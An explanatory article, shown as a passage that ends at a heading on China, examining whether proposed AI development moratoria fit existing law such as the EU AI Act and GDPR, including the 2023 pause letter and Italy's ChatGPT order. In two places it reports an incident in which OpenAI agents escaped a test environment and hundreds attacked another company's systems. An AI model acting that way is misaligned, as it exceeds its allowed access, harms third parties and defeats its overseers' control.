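# Whether calls for a moratorium on AI development are compatible with existing binding regulation

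## What a moratorium asks for and when regulation is binding

A moratorium on AI development halts a defined part of the work of building AI, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Scientists, campaigners, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed halts or slowdowns since March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Since then, governments have passed laws written for AI, above all the European Union's AI Act, and have applied older laws to it, such as those on competition, consumer protection and personal data.

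Some argue that people who call for a pause overlook law that already exists or is on its way. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, three think-tank analysts, made this argument in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a week after the 2023 letter. Civil rights law, consumer protection rules and agencies' powers to recall defective products already govern algorithmic systems, they wrote, and courts and regulators can build on these as actual problems arise. Supporters of a halt answer that such law does not cover the building of ever more capable systems, which is what they want stopped. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman co-sponsoring a bill for a halt, complained in September 2026 that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

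Both sides can often point to real laws and real gaps in regulation. Much of the disagreement arises because people have in mind different kinds of moratorium, laws at different stages of becoming binding, or different activities.

"AI moratorium" has also been used to mean nearly the opposite, a suspension of AI laws. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* recounts how European companies asked for a moratorium on the AI Act in 2025, and the R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* covers an American one. Here the term means a suspension of AI development unless stated otherwise.

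### Five kinds of proposal

The proposals differ in who would stop and in who, if anyone, would make them.

- One company stops alone. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.
- Companies stop or slow down by agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress.
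- A national statute compels them. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator has set safety rules.
- A treaty binds states, which then bind their companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through a pact between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train any one AI.
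- A prohibition lasts until its conditions hold. In late 2025 more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported.

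The categories overlap. The Sanders bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The signatories of the 2025 statement did not need to settle who would enforce their prohibition, which a statute or a treaty could carry out. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, wants the British government to lead. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting training. His proposal still belongs in the list because companies that agreed to halt completely would face the same legal problem as companies that agreed to slow down.

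A company that stops on its own can start again whenever it likes. Several companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. Sanders's office quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and similar statements from OpenAI and Meta. In an August 2026 letter to the heads of the three companies, Sanders said the time to pause had come and asked them to keep their promises, which he had no power to enforce. He ended the letter by warning that senators would act if the companies did not, in effect threatening to replace the companies' promises with a statute.

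An agreement between companies to stop removes one reason not to, the fear that rivals will carry on, but it creates a legal difficulty that a company acting alone does not have. Holland & Knight warn that an American court could treat such an agreement as an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce less, or more slowly, than they would if they competed. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

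The proposals also differ in how the halt would end. An end date is easy to check, but Finke points out that developers who expect the restriction to lapse can use the waiting time to prepare for a burst of growth. A condition can follow the danger more closely, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and Finke expects accuracy and ease of verification to conflict. Anyone could check whether a federal regulator exists and has published rules, though it might publish them without the danger having changed. Scientific consensus on safety is closer to what the signatories of the 2025 statement care about and much harder to establish. Past treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly concern a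 state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

### From bill to enforceable law

"There is already a law" can mean several things, because a law passes through stages. These can be far apart in time, as they are for the EU AI Act. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act uses "general-purpose models" to mean models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

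| Stage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A text is before a legislature and binds nobody | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in Congress since September 2026 |
| Adopted | Lawmakers have completed the steps that make the text law | The AI Act, June 2024 |
| In force | The law legally exists, though its duties may start later | The AI Act, from 1 August 2024 |
| Applicable | Those whom a given duty covers must obey it | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, from 2 August 2025 |
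| Enforceable | An authority or court can act against a breach | The same duties, from 2 August 2026 |

Makers of general-purpose models thus spent a year under duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. According to the amended *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers left Article 101, which covers fines for these companies, out of the August 2025 start. For models already on the market by then, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). Most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those the Act lists in sensitive areas of life, start only in December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026, but the Act itself stayed in force.

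Even specialists use the terms loosely. Cleary Gottlieb wrote of the model rules "entering into force" in August 2025, but the Act had entered into force a year earlier. The habit of citing a bill as though it were law is more misleading. *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, in The Conversation, noted that when the 2023 letter appeared, government responses in Canada stressed that the country did have legislation. The legislation they cited, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was still a bill at the time.

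A measure can also fail after a legislature passes it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, mentions a Virginia bill on biased AI systems that the governor vetoed, and laws on election deepfakes in Hawaii and California that federal courts blocked on free-speech grounds. A company that relied only on the statutes in Hawaii or California would have misjudged which rules could be enforced against it.

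Regulation is binding when those it covers must obey it and a public authority or court can enforce it. The AI Act is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, so its duties apply across the EU without each country first copying them into national law. The Act is accompanied by a Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models, which Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A company that declines to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

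Company policies are weaker still, since the company that writes one can usually rewrite it. A statute can give such a policy legal force. Curl and Rozenshtein report that California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to comply with its own published safety framework. The developer still chooses what to promise in that framework.

Two events in June 2026 show why the distinction between binding orders and voluntary compliance matters even when the outcome looks the same. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to the public one returned on 1 July. In the same month OpenAI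 delayed a model because the government asked it to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's leverage over OpenAI to voluntary agreements. OpenAI complied under protest, although no order required it to.

### Training, release and use

A developer trains a model and may release it to others. The developer or its customers then run the trained model, which engineers call inference. Lawmakers can regulate any of these activities, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the others.

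Illinois responded to worries about chatbots and mental health by banning AI therapy chatbots. The ban restricts use, so a company may still build any model it likes as long as nobody offers it as a therapist. A Tennessee bill responding to the same worries would make it a felony to train a language model to give emotional support, so the offence would be complete before anyone used the model. Curl and Rozenshtein, who cite both, hold that interventions are blunter the further upstream they apply. A ban on training removes a model's good uses along with the bad ones, while a ban on one use leaves the model available for others.

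Most proposed halts to AI development target training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, describes a regime that forbids prohibited training runs, gathers large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and lets people keep using existing systems because these are not catastrophically dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep earning revenue, while frontier progress would stop or nearly stop. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might generate training data in advance for later use, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

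A cap on training compute is even looser. Finke expects AI to keep improving even if the cap is below the levels in common use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computing power. A moratorium defined by the size of training runs might therefore slow progress without halting it.

Much of the AI Act starts to apply at release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Between training and public release, staff may use a new model inside the company for months, perhaps to help build its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers a general-purpose model once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service, even an internal one, but that experiments before that point do not by themselves make the Act apply.

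The civil rights, consumer and product laws that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole listed apply mainly to how people use AI systems and to the harm those systems cause. That is the right approach for anyone worried about discrimination by a hiring program, and a halt to training would sacrifice medical and scientific gains for little benefit. But anyone worried about loss of control has reason to take the July 2026 incident seriously. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, took part in an internal test, and hundreds went on to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The damage came before any release of that model. Laws against computer intrusion cover such conduct, but they apply after the attack and do not require a licence for the training that preceded it or set limits on that training.

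Perez finds too few powers to stop AI systems, even those already running. Of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies who coordinates the stop or when operation may resume. This supports the advocates' complaint about gaps in the law, but it does not show that halting training is the remedy, since Perez mostly proposes ways to make systems in operation easier to stop.

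### Three questions of compatibility

Asking whether a moratorium is compatible with existing regulation can mean asking any of several questions with separate answers: whether its proponents took account of the law, whether a company could obey both, or whether either would strengthen or weaken the other.

The easiest kind of compatibility to achieve is usually that a company can obey both a moratorium and existing law. A law that sets conditions for releasing a model does not require anyone to train another, so a company that stops training does not break it. The two would conflict if, for example, a law required the halted activity to continue or prohibited the way the halt was brought about.

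Suppose a country requires developers to test large models for dangerous capabilities before release and send the results to a regulator that can fine them. The law is applicable and enforceable. A group of scientists publishes a letter calling for a one-year halt to all training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale). The scientists don't mention the testing law, so their proposal fails on awareness. A company could still comply with both by halting those training runs and continuing to test the models it releases. The proposal's effect on the law is uncertain. The regulator might use the year to write better tests, or ministers might put off hiring people to run the tests because no larger models are coming.

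Suppose next that the country's three largest developers sign a contract with one another to carry out the proposal, and that the contract takes full account of the AI testing law. Carrying it out may still be unlawful, because the country's competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

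## The 2023 pause letter and the EU law then being drafted

The EU's institutions had been working on the AI Act for almost two years when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter in March 2023. The letter mentions neither the Act nor any other statute. Critics soon complained that the signatories wanted to start from scratch when regulation was already on its way. That complaint applies more to the letter than to the institute, which had been lobbying on the Act since at least May 2022.

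### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter's date of 22 March. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

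The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that people could keep using systems already on the market. It also suggests that a threshold of training computation could define "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase the letter leaves undefined.

The letter calls for companies to agree to a pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they don't. It does not say what law would let a government do this, or whether competition law would let rival companies stop together. Its closest thing to a legal argument is a footnote claiming "ample legal precedent" for the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard. The footnote cites the OECD's AI Principles, which are not binding. The quoted passage requires only that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much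 lower standard.

The letter's signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" AI governance, and listed seven measures it should include at a minimum. On 12 April the Future of Life Institute followed up with a brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which turned most of the list into recommendations. Unlike the letter, the brief refers to many laws and bills.

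| Measure in the letter | Law or bill cited for it in the April brief |
|---|---|
| New and capable regulatory authorities for AI | The AI Board in the draft AI Act; a US commission that Representative Ted Lieu had announced legislation to create |
| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | US export licensing for advanced chips, which does not cover training inside the United States |
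| Provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real from synthetic content and to track leaked models | The draft AI Act's rule that users must know they are dealing with an AI system; a similar Californian law |
| Auditing and certification | The draft AI Act's conformity assessments for high-risk systems |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | None |
| Public funding for technical safety research | None |
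| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No matching recommendation |

Of the entries in the right-hand column, only the export controls and the Californian law were binding at the time. The institute was a little careless in writing that the draft AI Act "already requires" conformity assessments, which a high-risk system has to pass before anyone deploys it.

### How the institute treated the draft Act

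The Future of Life Institute, the pause letter's main author, knew about the AI Act when the letter was published. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not deal with general-purpose AI. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) suggested wording for several articles on the subject, ten months before the letter. Politico later reported, according to NEWS.am, that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments with it. The FAQs of 31 March 2023 also list the AI Act and a proposed EU directive on AI liability among the initiatives the institute had supported.

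In its April brief, the institute treated the draft Act as a good start that other countries should copy and the EU should extend. Its first recommendation was mandatory third-party audits for models that are general-purpose, use large amounts of computing power in training, or are likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The institute thought governments could base such a scheme on the Act's conformity assessments, and it wanted jurisdictions worldwide to adopt it. It complained that the American government offered only a voluntary framework, under which a company could identify a risk to society and simply "accept" it.

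The second recommendation went well beyond the Act. Governments would make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, monitor data centres, and regulate the supply of chips so that firmware could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. These measures would control training itself, because a developer that failed the assessment could not start. They are the closest the brief comes to turning the pause into a permanent legal power.

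The institute meant these recommendations to stand whether or not laboratories heeded its call. It conceded that governments might not manage all of them within six months, but argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. The brief also describes the pause somewhat differently from the letter, as lasting until laboratories have protocols that ensure their systems are safe. On that reading, the pause would last at least six months and end only once those protocols were in place.

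By July the Act had reached its final negotiations between the Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, set out what the institute wanted from them:

- An independent body, and not the company itself, should assess general-purpose systems before release.
- Negotiators should delete a clause in the Council's text that let providers escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions.
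- Providers should check who their customers are and whether they use the systems as declared.
- A new EU AI Office should oversee enforcement, and developers should tell it their release plans for systems still under development.
- The rules should be in the Act itself, because leaving them for the Commission to write later would add to the delay.

Brakel and Uuk did not ask for a pause, and their recommendations did not include the April proposal to make computing power conditional on a risk assessment. Most of what they wanted would take effect at or after release. A developer could have complied with all of these amendments whether it stopped training or trained a model far larger than GPT-4. The institute was asking companies to halt and legislators to strengthen the Act. These requests were compatible, but the institute no longer tried to use the Act to bring about a halt.

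### The critics and the laws they wanted

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, who also co-wrote the R Street Institute's case against a pause, stated the objection most clearly. He told TechTarget, in *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, that the letter's apparent premise, that "we need a fundamentally new governance regime for AI", "couldn't be further from the truth". He said governments should instead "upgrade the legislative and regulatory efforts already underway", citing the AI Act and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Biden administration had published in October 2022.

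Meserole had some grounds for reading the letter this way, since "new and capable regulatory authorities" come first on its list. But his examples were a bill and a guideline, neither of which was binding in March 2023, and by asking governments to upgrade them he accepted that they were not yet good enough. After the April brief, which proposed building on the Act's conformity assessments, he and the institute differed fairly little on European law. They still disagreed about whether companies should stop training in the meantime.

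The White House gave a similar but vaguer answer. At the 30 March briefing, a reporter told Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, that the signatories wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the Blueprint directly addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023). She then mentioned a "comprehensive process" at least five times in a few minutes, and had nothing to announce. Her reply shows that officials were paying attention, but it is a weak answer to people asking for rules, because the Blueprint offers practices that AI developers "can use" and sets no penalty for ignoring them.

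In the R Street piece, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole came closest to calling existing law sufficient. The laws they relied on were at least binding, but those laws do not cover training.

Hodan Omaar and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected on different grounds. Omaar told TechTarget that the letter would distract policy conversations from making AI systems safe "to simply how to make them stop". In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, Castro wrote that the United States and its allies should keep advancing all branches of AI research, and warned that a pause would give China an advantage. He thought the risk for most people was that AI would reach hospitals and workplaces too slowly. Neither argued that existing law was enough, and their objections would apply even in a country with no AI law.

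The position of Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), is harder to classify. In *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interview published by TUM, he complained that the letter distracted people from existing instruments, such as the OECD principles, with their 400 or more implementation tools, and American guidance on detecting bias. This resembles Meserole's view, but Gasser said the essential question was whether anyone implemented these instruments, and he pointed to Italy's interim ban on ChatGPT, then only days old, as a sign of how much remained unclear. He wanted "clear legal rules", outright prohibitions on some uses, and risk management from development through to use, and he thought the EU was right to take this approach. He doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide pause or put in place the regulations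 the letter called for within six months. He suggested that the prominent signatories would do more good by pressing the gridlocked US Congress to legislate.

The sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more binding law than Europe was then offering. The letter's first footnote cites the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. The people who wrote it responded in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed recommendations they agreed with, such as watermarking. They argued that the signatories had ignored harms that were already happening, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They asked for "regulation that enforces transparency", which would require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures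 and be accountable for what their products generate.

Two weeks later, some of the same people turned to the AI Act. Timnit Gebru, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, was among the researchers who led a policy brief announced in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. They argued that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI throughout the product cycle, including its original development, and that a legal disclaimer should not relieve developers of responsibility. Hendrix (2023) reported on the brief in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* on 13 April, the day after the Future of Life Institute published its own policy brief. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch likewise dismissed talk of AI doom as "a red herring" and, in the same statement, called for rules on general-purpose AI in the Act.

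So people who strongly disagreed about the risks were asking the same legislators for much the same thing. Brakel and Uuk's July attack on the disclaimer clause could have come from Gebru's group. The two sides did disagree about method. The AI Now brief warned that writing narrow evaluation methods into law could produce "a superficial checkbox exercise", while the Future of Life Institute wanted audits against a range of benchmarks. But Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors did not think existing law was enough, though the headlines might suggest they did.

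### The parliamentarians' reply

Twelve Members of the European Parliament replied in mid-April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. All twelve had worked on the draft AI Act, so they were well placed to judge whether it already dealt with the problem. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei led the Parliament's work on the Act as co-rapporteurs. Eight others were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups, and the remaining two had drafted committee opinions on the Act. The twelve came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

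They shared some of the letter's concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They nevertheless agreed with what they called its core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI called for "significant political attention". This is a generous paraphrase. Most readers would have said that the core message was to stop training for six months, and on that the twelve neither agreed nor offered an alternative halt. (The Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post printed has them calling for "political action", which commits them to rather more than the word in their own text.)

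In their reply, the members described the Act as a "risk-based legislative tool" for specific high-risk uses. They said they were convinced that powerful general-purpose systems also needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules", which they promised to provide within the framework of the Act. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit on governing principles, and asked companies to make their models safer and be more open with regulators. They also called on other countries, including undemocratic ones, to "exercise restraint".

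The members of the European Parliament drafting the law conceded a point to the letter's signatories. If they thought that rules for high-risk uses would not by themselves cover models like GPT-4, then "the EU is already regulating this" was not an adequate answer to the letter in spring 2023. They also admitted that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had anticipated, and wanted the additional rules to cover the development of such systems as well as their deployment.

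Meserole could still cite the members' remedy as support, however. They proposed amending a bill already before them rather than creating a new regime or imposing a moratorium, which is about as close to upgrading an existing effort as a legislature can come. The Future of Life Institute did not seem to mind. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that he was "delighted" with the reply and that a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. He said the members could think what they liked about whether the letter was alarmist "as long as they do the right thing".

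EU proposals to regulate general-purpose models predate the letter. The Council included general-purpose AI in the common position it adopted on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) and press accounts of the text, although Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) points out that it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. On 14 March 2023, Tudorache and Benifei presented proposals that would have required OpenAI to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, and to document the risks it could not mitigate. Meyer (2023) described them the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, a week before the date on the letter. By July, the Parliament's text contained duties for makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications,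 in Article 28b, which Brakel and Uuk welcomed.

The two rapporteurs had therefore already proposed the specific rules they promised in April. The twelve members said that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them to reflect on their work. The scholarly article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* also traces the debate over specific rules to the unprecedented popularity of such systems. The letter may have made the amendments easier or faster to pass, and the institute's direct lobbying may have shaped their wording, but no document here shows that the letter caused the amendments.

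### Whether regulation was already coming

A six-month pause from the date on the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. (The "Stochastic Parrots" statement on the letter gives its release date as 28 March, which makes little difference.) Comparing the pause's end date with the dates of the Act's main steps is a fair test of the critics' claim.

| Date | Step | Distance from the end of the pause |
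|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position, including general-purpose AI | 9 months before |
| 14 March 2023 | The Parliament's rapporteurs present their proposals on it | 6 months before |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal on the Act | Less than 3 months after |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament votes for the Act | Nearly 6 months after |
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models must obey their duties | 22 months after |
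| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 34 months after |

The critics were right that regulation was coming. The first two rows predate the letter, and the Act passed with rules for general-purpose models. But anyone who expected regulation soon was wrong. TechTarget told its readers in March 2023 to expect the Act to pass that year. When the deal arrived in December, Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) advised clients that most of it would probably become enforceable in 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than 40 months after the letter, and did not include a general power to license training. In the meantime, companies trained several generations of models more powerful than GPT-4.

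If every laboratory had complied, a six-month pause would have ended before the negotiators agreed on a text, and laboratories could have resumed training with no new European duty on them. The institute, however, had asked for *at least* six months and said in its FAQs that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who was the letter's most prominent academic signatory, gave the slowness of legislation as a reason to sign. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that laws and frameworks take time, so people needed to put the issue on the agenda quickly. Gasser, by contrast, concluded that the pause was pointless because nobody could regulate this in six months. If the aim was to bridge the gap until enforceable law arrived, a pause would have had to last more than three years, a far larger request than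 the one that 30,000 people eventually signed.

Slow lawmaking helped in one respect, because the Act was still unfinished when ChatGPT appeared and legislators could revise it. Meyer noted that the Commission's 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on chatbots beyond minimal transparency duties, and that ChatGPT had made it look antiquated. If the EU had moved as fast as its critics wanted, it might have had a binding AI law in early 2023 that did not address the models the letter was about. This lends some support to the institute's argument for keeping the technology fixed during lawmaking, since legislators could have drafted rules for GPT-4 without wondering what would replace it. But they might also have felt less urgency with no larger model on the way. No laboratory joined the proposed pause, so there is no evidence for either effect.

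### The verdict after six and twelve months

Tegmark said in September 2023 that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. He blamed their failure to pause on a "race to the bottom", as The Guardian (2023) reported. A campaigner has obvious reason to say this after a request fails, but there is some evidence that signatories held this view from the start. Bengio had called the hope of persuading the companies "slim" when he explained why he signed, and the FAQs had described the letter as a way to "channel the political will".

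The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported that the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. The signatories quoted there disagreed about how much this progress mattered. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, called it a "relief" that governments were speeding up. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studies AI, saw a lot of talk and many photo opportunities, and said, "No new laws have passed." Marcus was right about binding regulation, at least in Europe, where the EU law was still a draft on the day the pause would have ended. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wanted leaders to have the legal and technical means to halt development when it became dangerous, and said that the "steering wheel and brakes" did not yet exist.

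The European Parliament voted for the AI Act nine days before the letter's first anniversary. In *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), the Future of Life Institute celebrated the vote as the result of years of work. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, listed it as perhaps the most significant development of the year, alongside an American executive order on sharing safety test results and a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. He wrote that the companies had not paused and if anything had sped up, and that the building and release of the most powerful systems was "still largely ungoverned". He repeated the letter's proposals for audited safety protocols, stronger regulators, liability and money for safety research, and called them more urgent than ever. Having concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", he addressed that demand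 to lawmakers and did not ask the laboratories for another six-month pause.

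## Products halted under rules already in force: Italy and China

No laboratory stopped training because of the 2023 letter. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within days of the letter because a data protection authority ordered it to under a 2016 law. China has gone further since August 2023, requiring companies to register many generative AI services before the public can use them. Aguirre has cited the Chinese rules as proof that governments can slow AI releases.

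### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March, eight days after the date on the pause letter, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

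The authority used Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a national regulator to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or for good. Ignoring the order could have brought a fine or up to two years in prison. In the order, Garante Privacy (2023) alleged four main faults:

- OpenAI did not tell people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, what it did with their data.
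- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which made the processing inaccurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

The authority's president signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. In a mailing-list discussion that month, Carlo Blengino complained that the order does not explain why the matter was so urgent. The complaint seems fair, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and the faults listed in the order were not new.

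OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, 2023). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). A commentary in Il Foglio (2023) said Italy's data protection authority had reminded the public that data protection law already regulated AI. Critics of the pause letter had been making a similar point by citing bills and voluntary guidelines, but data protection law was a better example than most of theirs.

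On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the stop once OpenAI had carried out the first seven of the nine measures listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The table groups some of the measures together. OpenAI's responses come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision fining the company.

| What the authority required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
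|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data in training, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and linked to it from the login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Provided forms for objecting and opting out |
| Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
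| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest", a basis that does not require consent |
| Ask users their age when the service resumes | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
| Plan and introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
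| Run a public information campaign agreed with the authority | 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview, newspaper notices and a web page without agreeing them first, and the authority objected |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) announced the service's return the same day, about four weeks after the order.

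### The fine and its annulment

The inquiry continued for another year and a half. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign, announcing the decision in December. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach and had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an appropriate legal basis (Garante Privacy, 2024). The other findings concerned transparency, age checks and the information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

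OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority notified its charges. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland, whatever kind of violation it concerned (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and so did not consider the other nine.

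The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, a point the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in an analysis reported by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up European enforcement as "one fine, zero survivors", though it describes the underlying findings as hard to contest. OpenAI's own file lends some support to that view. The assessment of ChatGPT's effects on data protection that the company gave the authority was first drafted in February 2023, almost three months after launch. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm wrote that the procedural defeat amounted in practice to a defeat on the merits. The authority does not seem to have appealed.

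The annulment did not affect the 2023 stop, which OpenAI had not challenged in that case, but it does make another such stop harder. The Italian authority can now act alone against a company with its EU base in Ireland only in exceptional cases, such as when it urgently needs provisional measures to protect people's rights. The authority has used its power to limit processing at least once more, in early 2025, against the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

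### Registration before release in China

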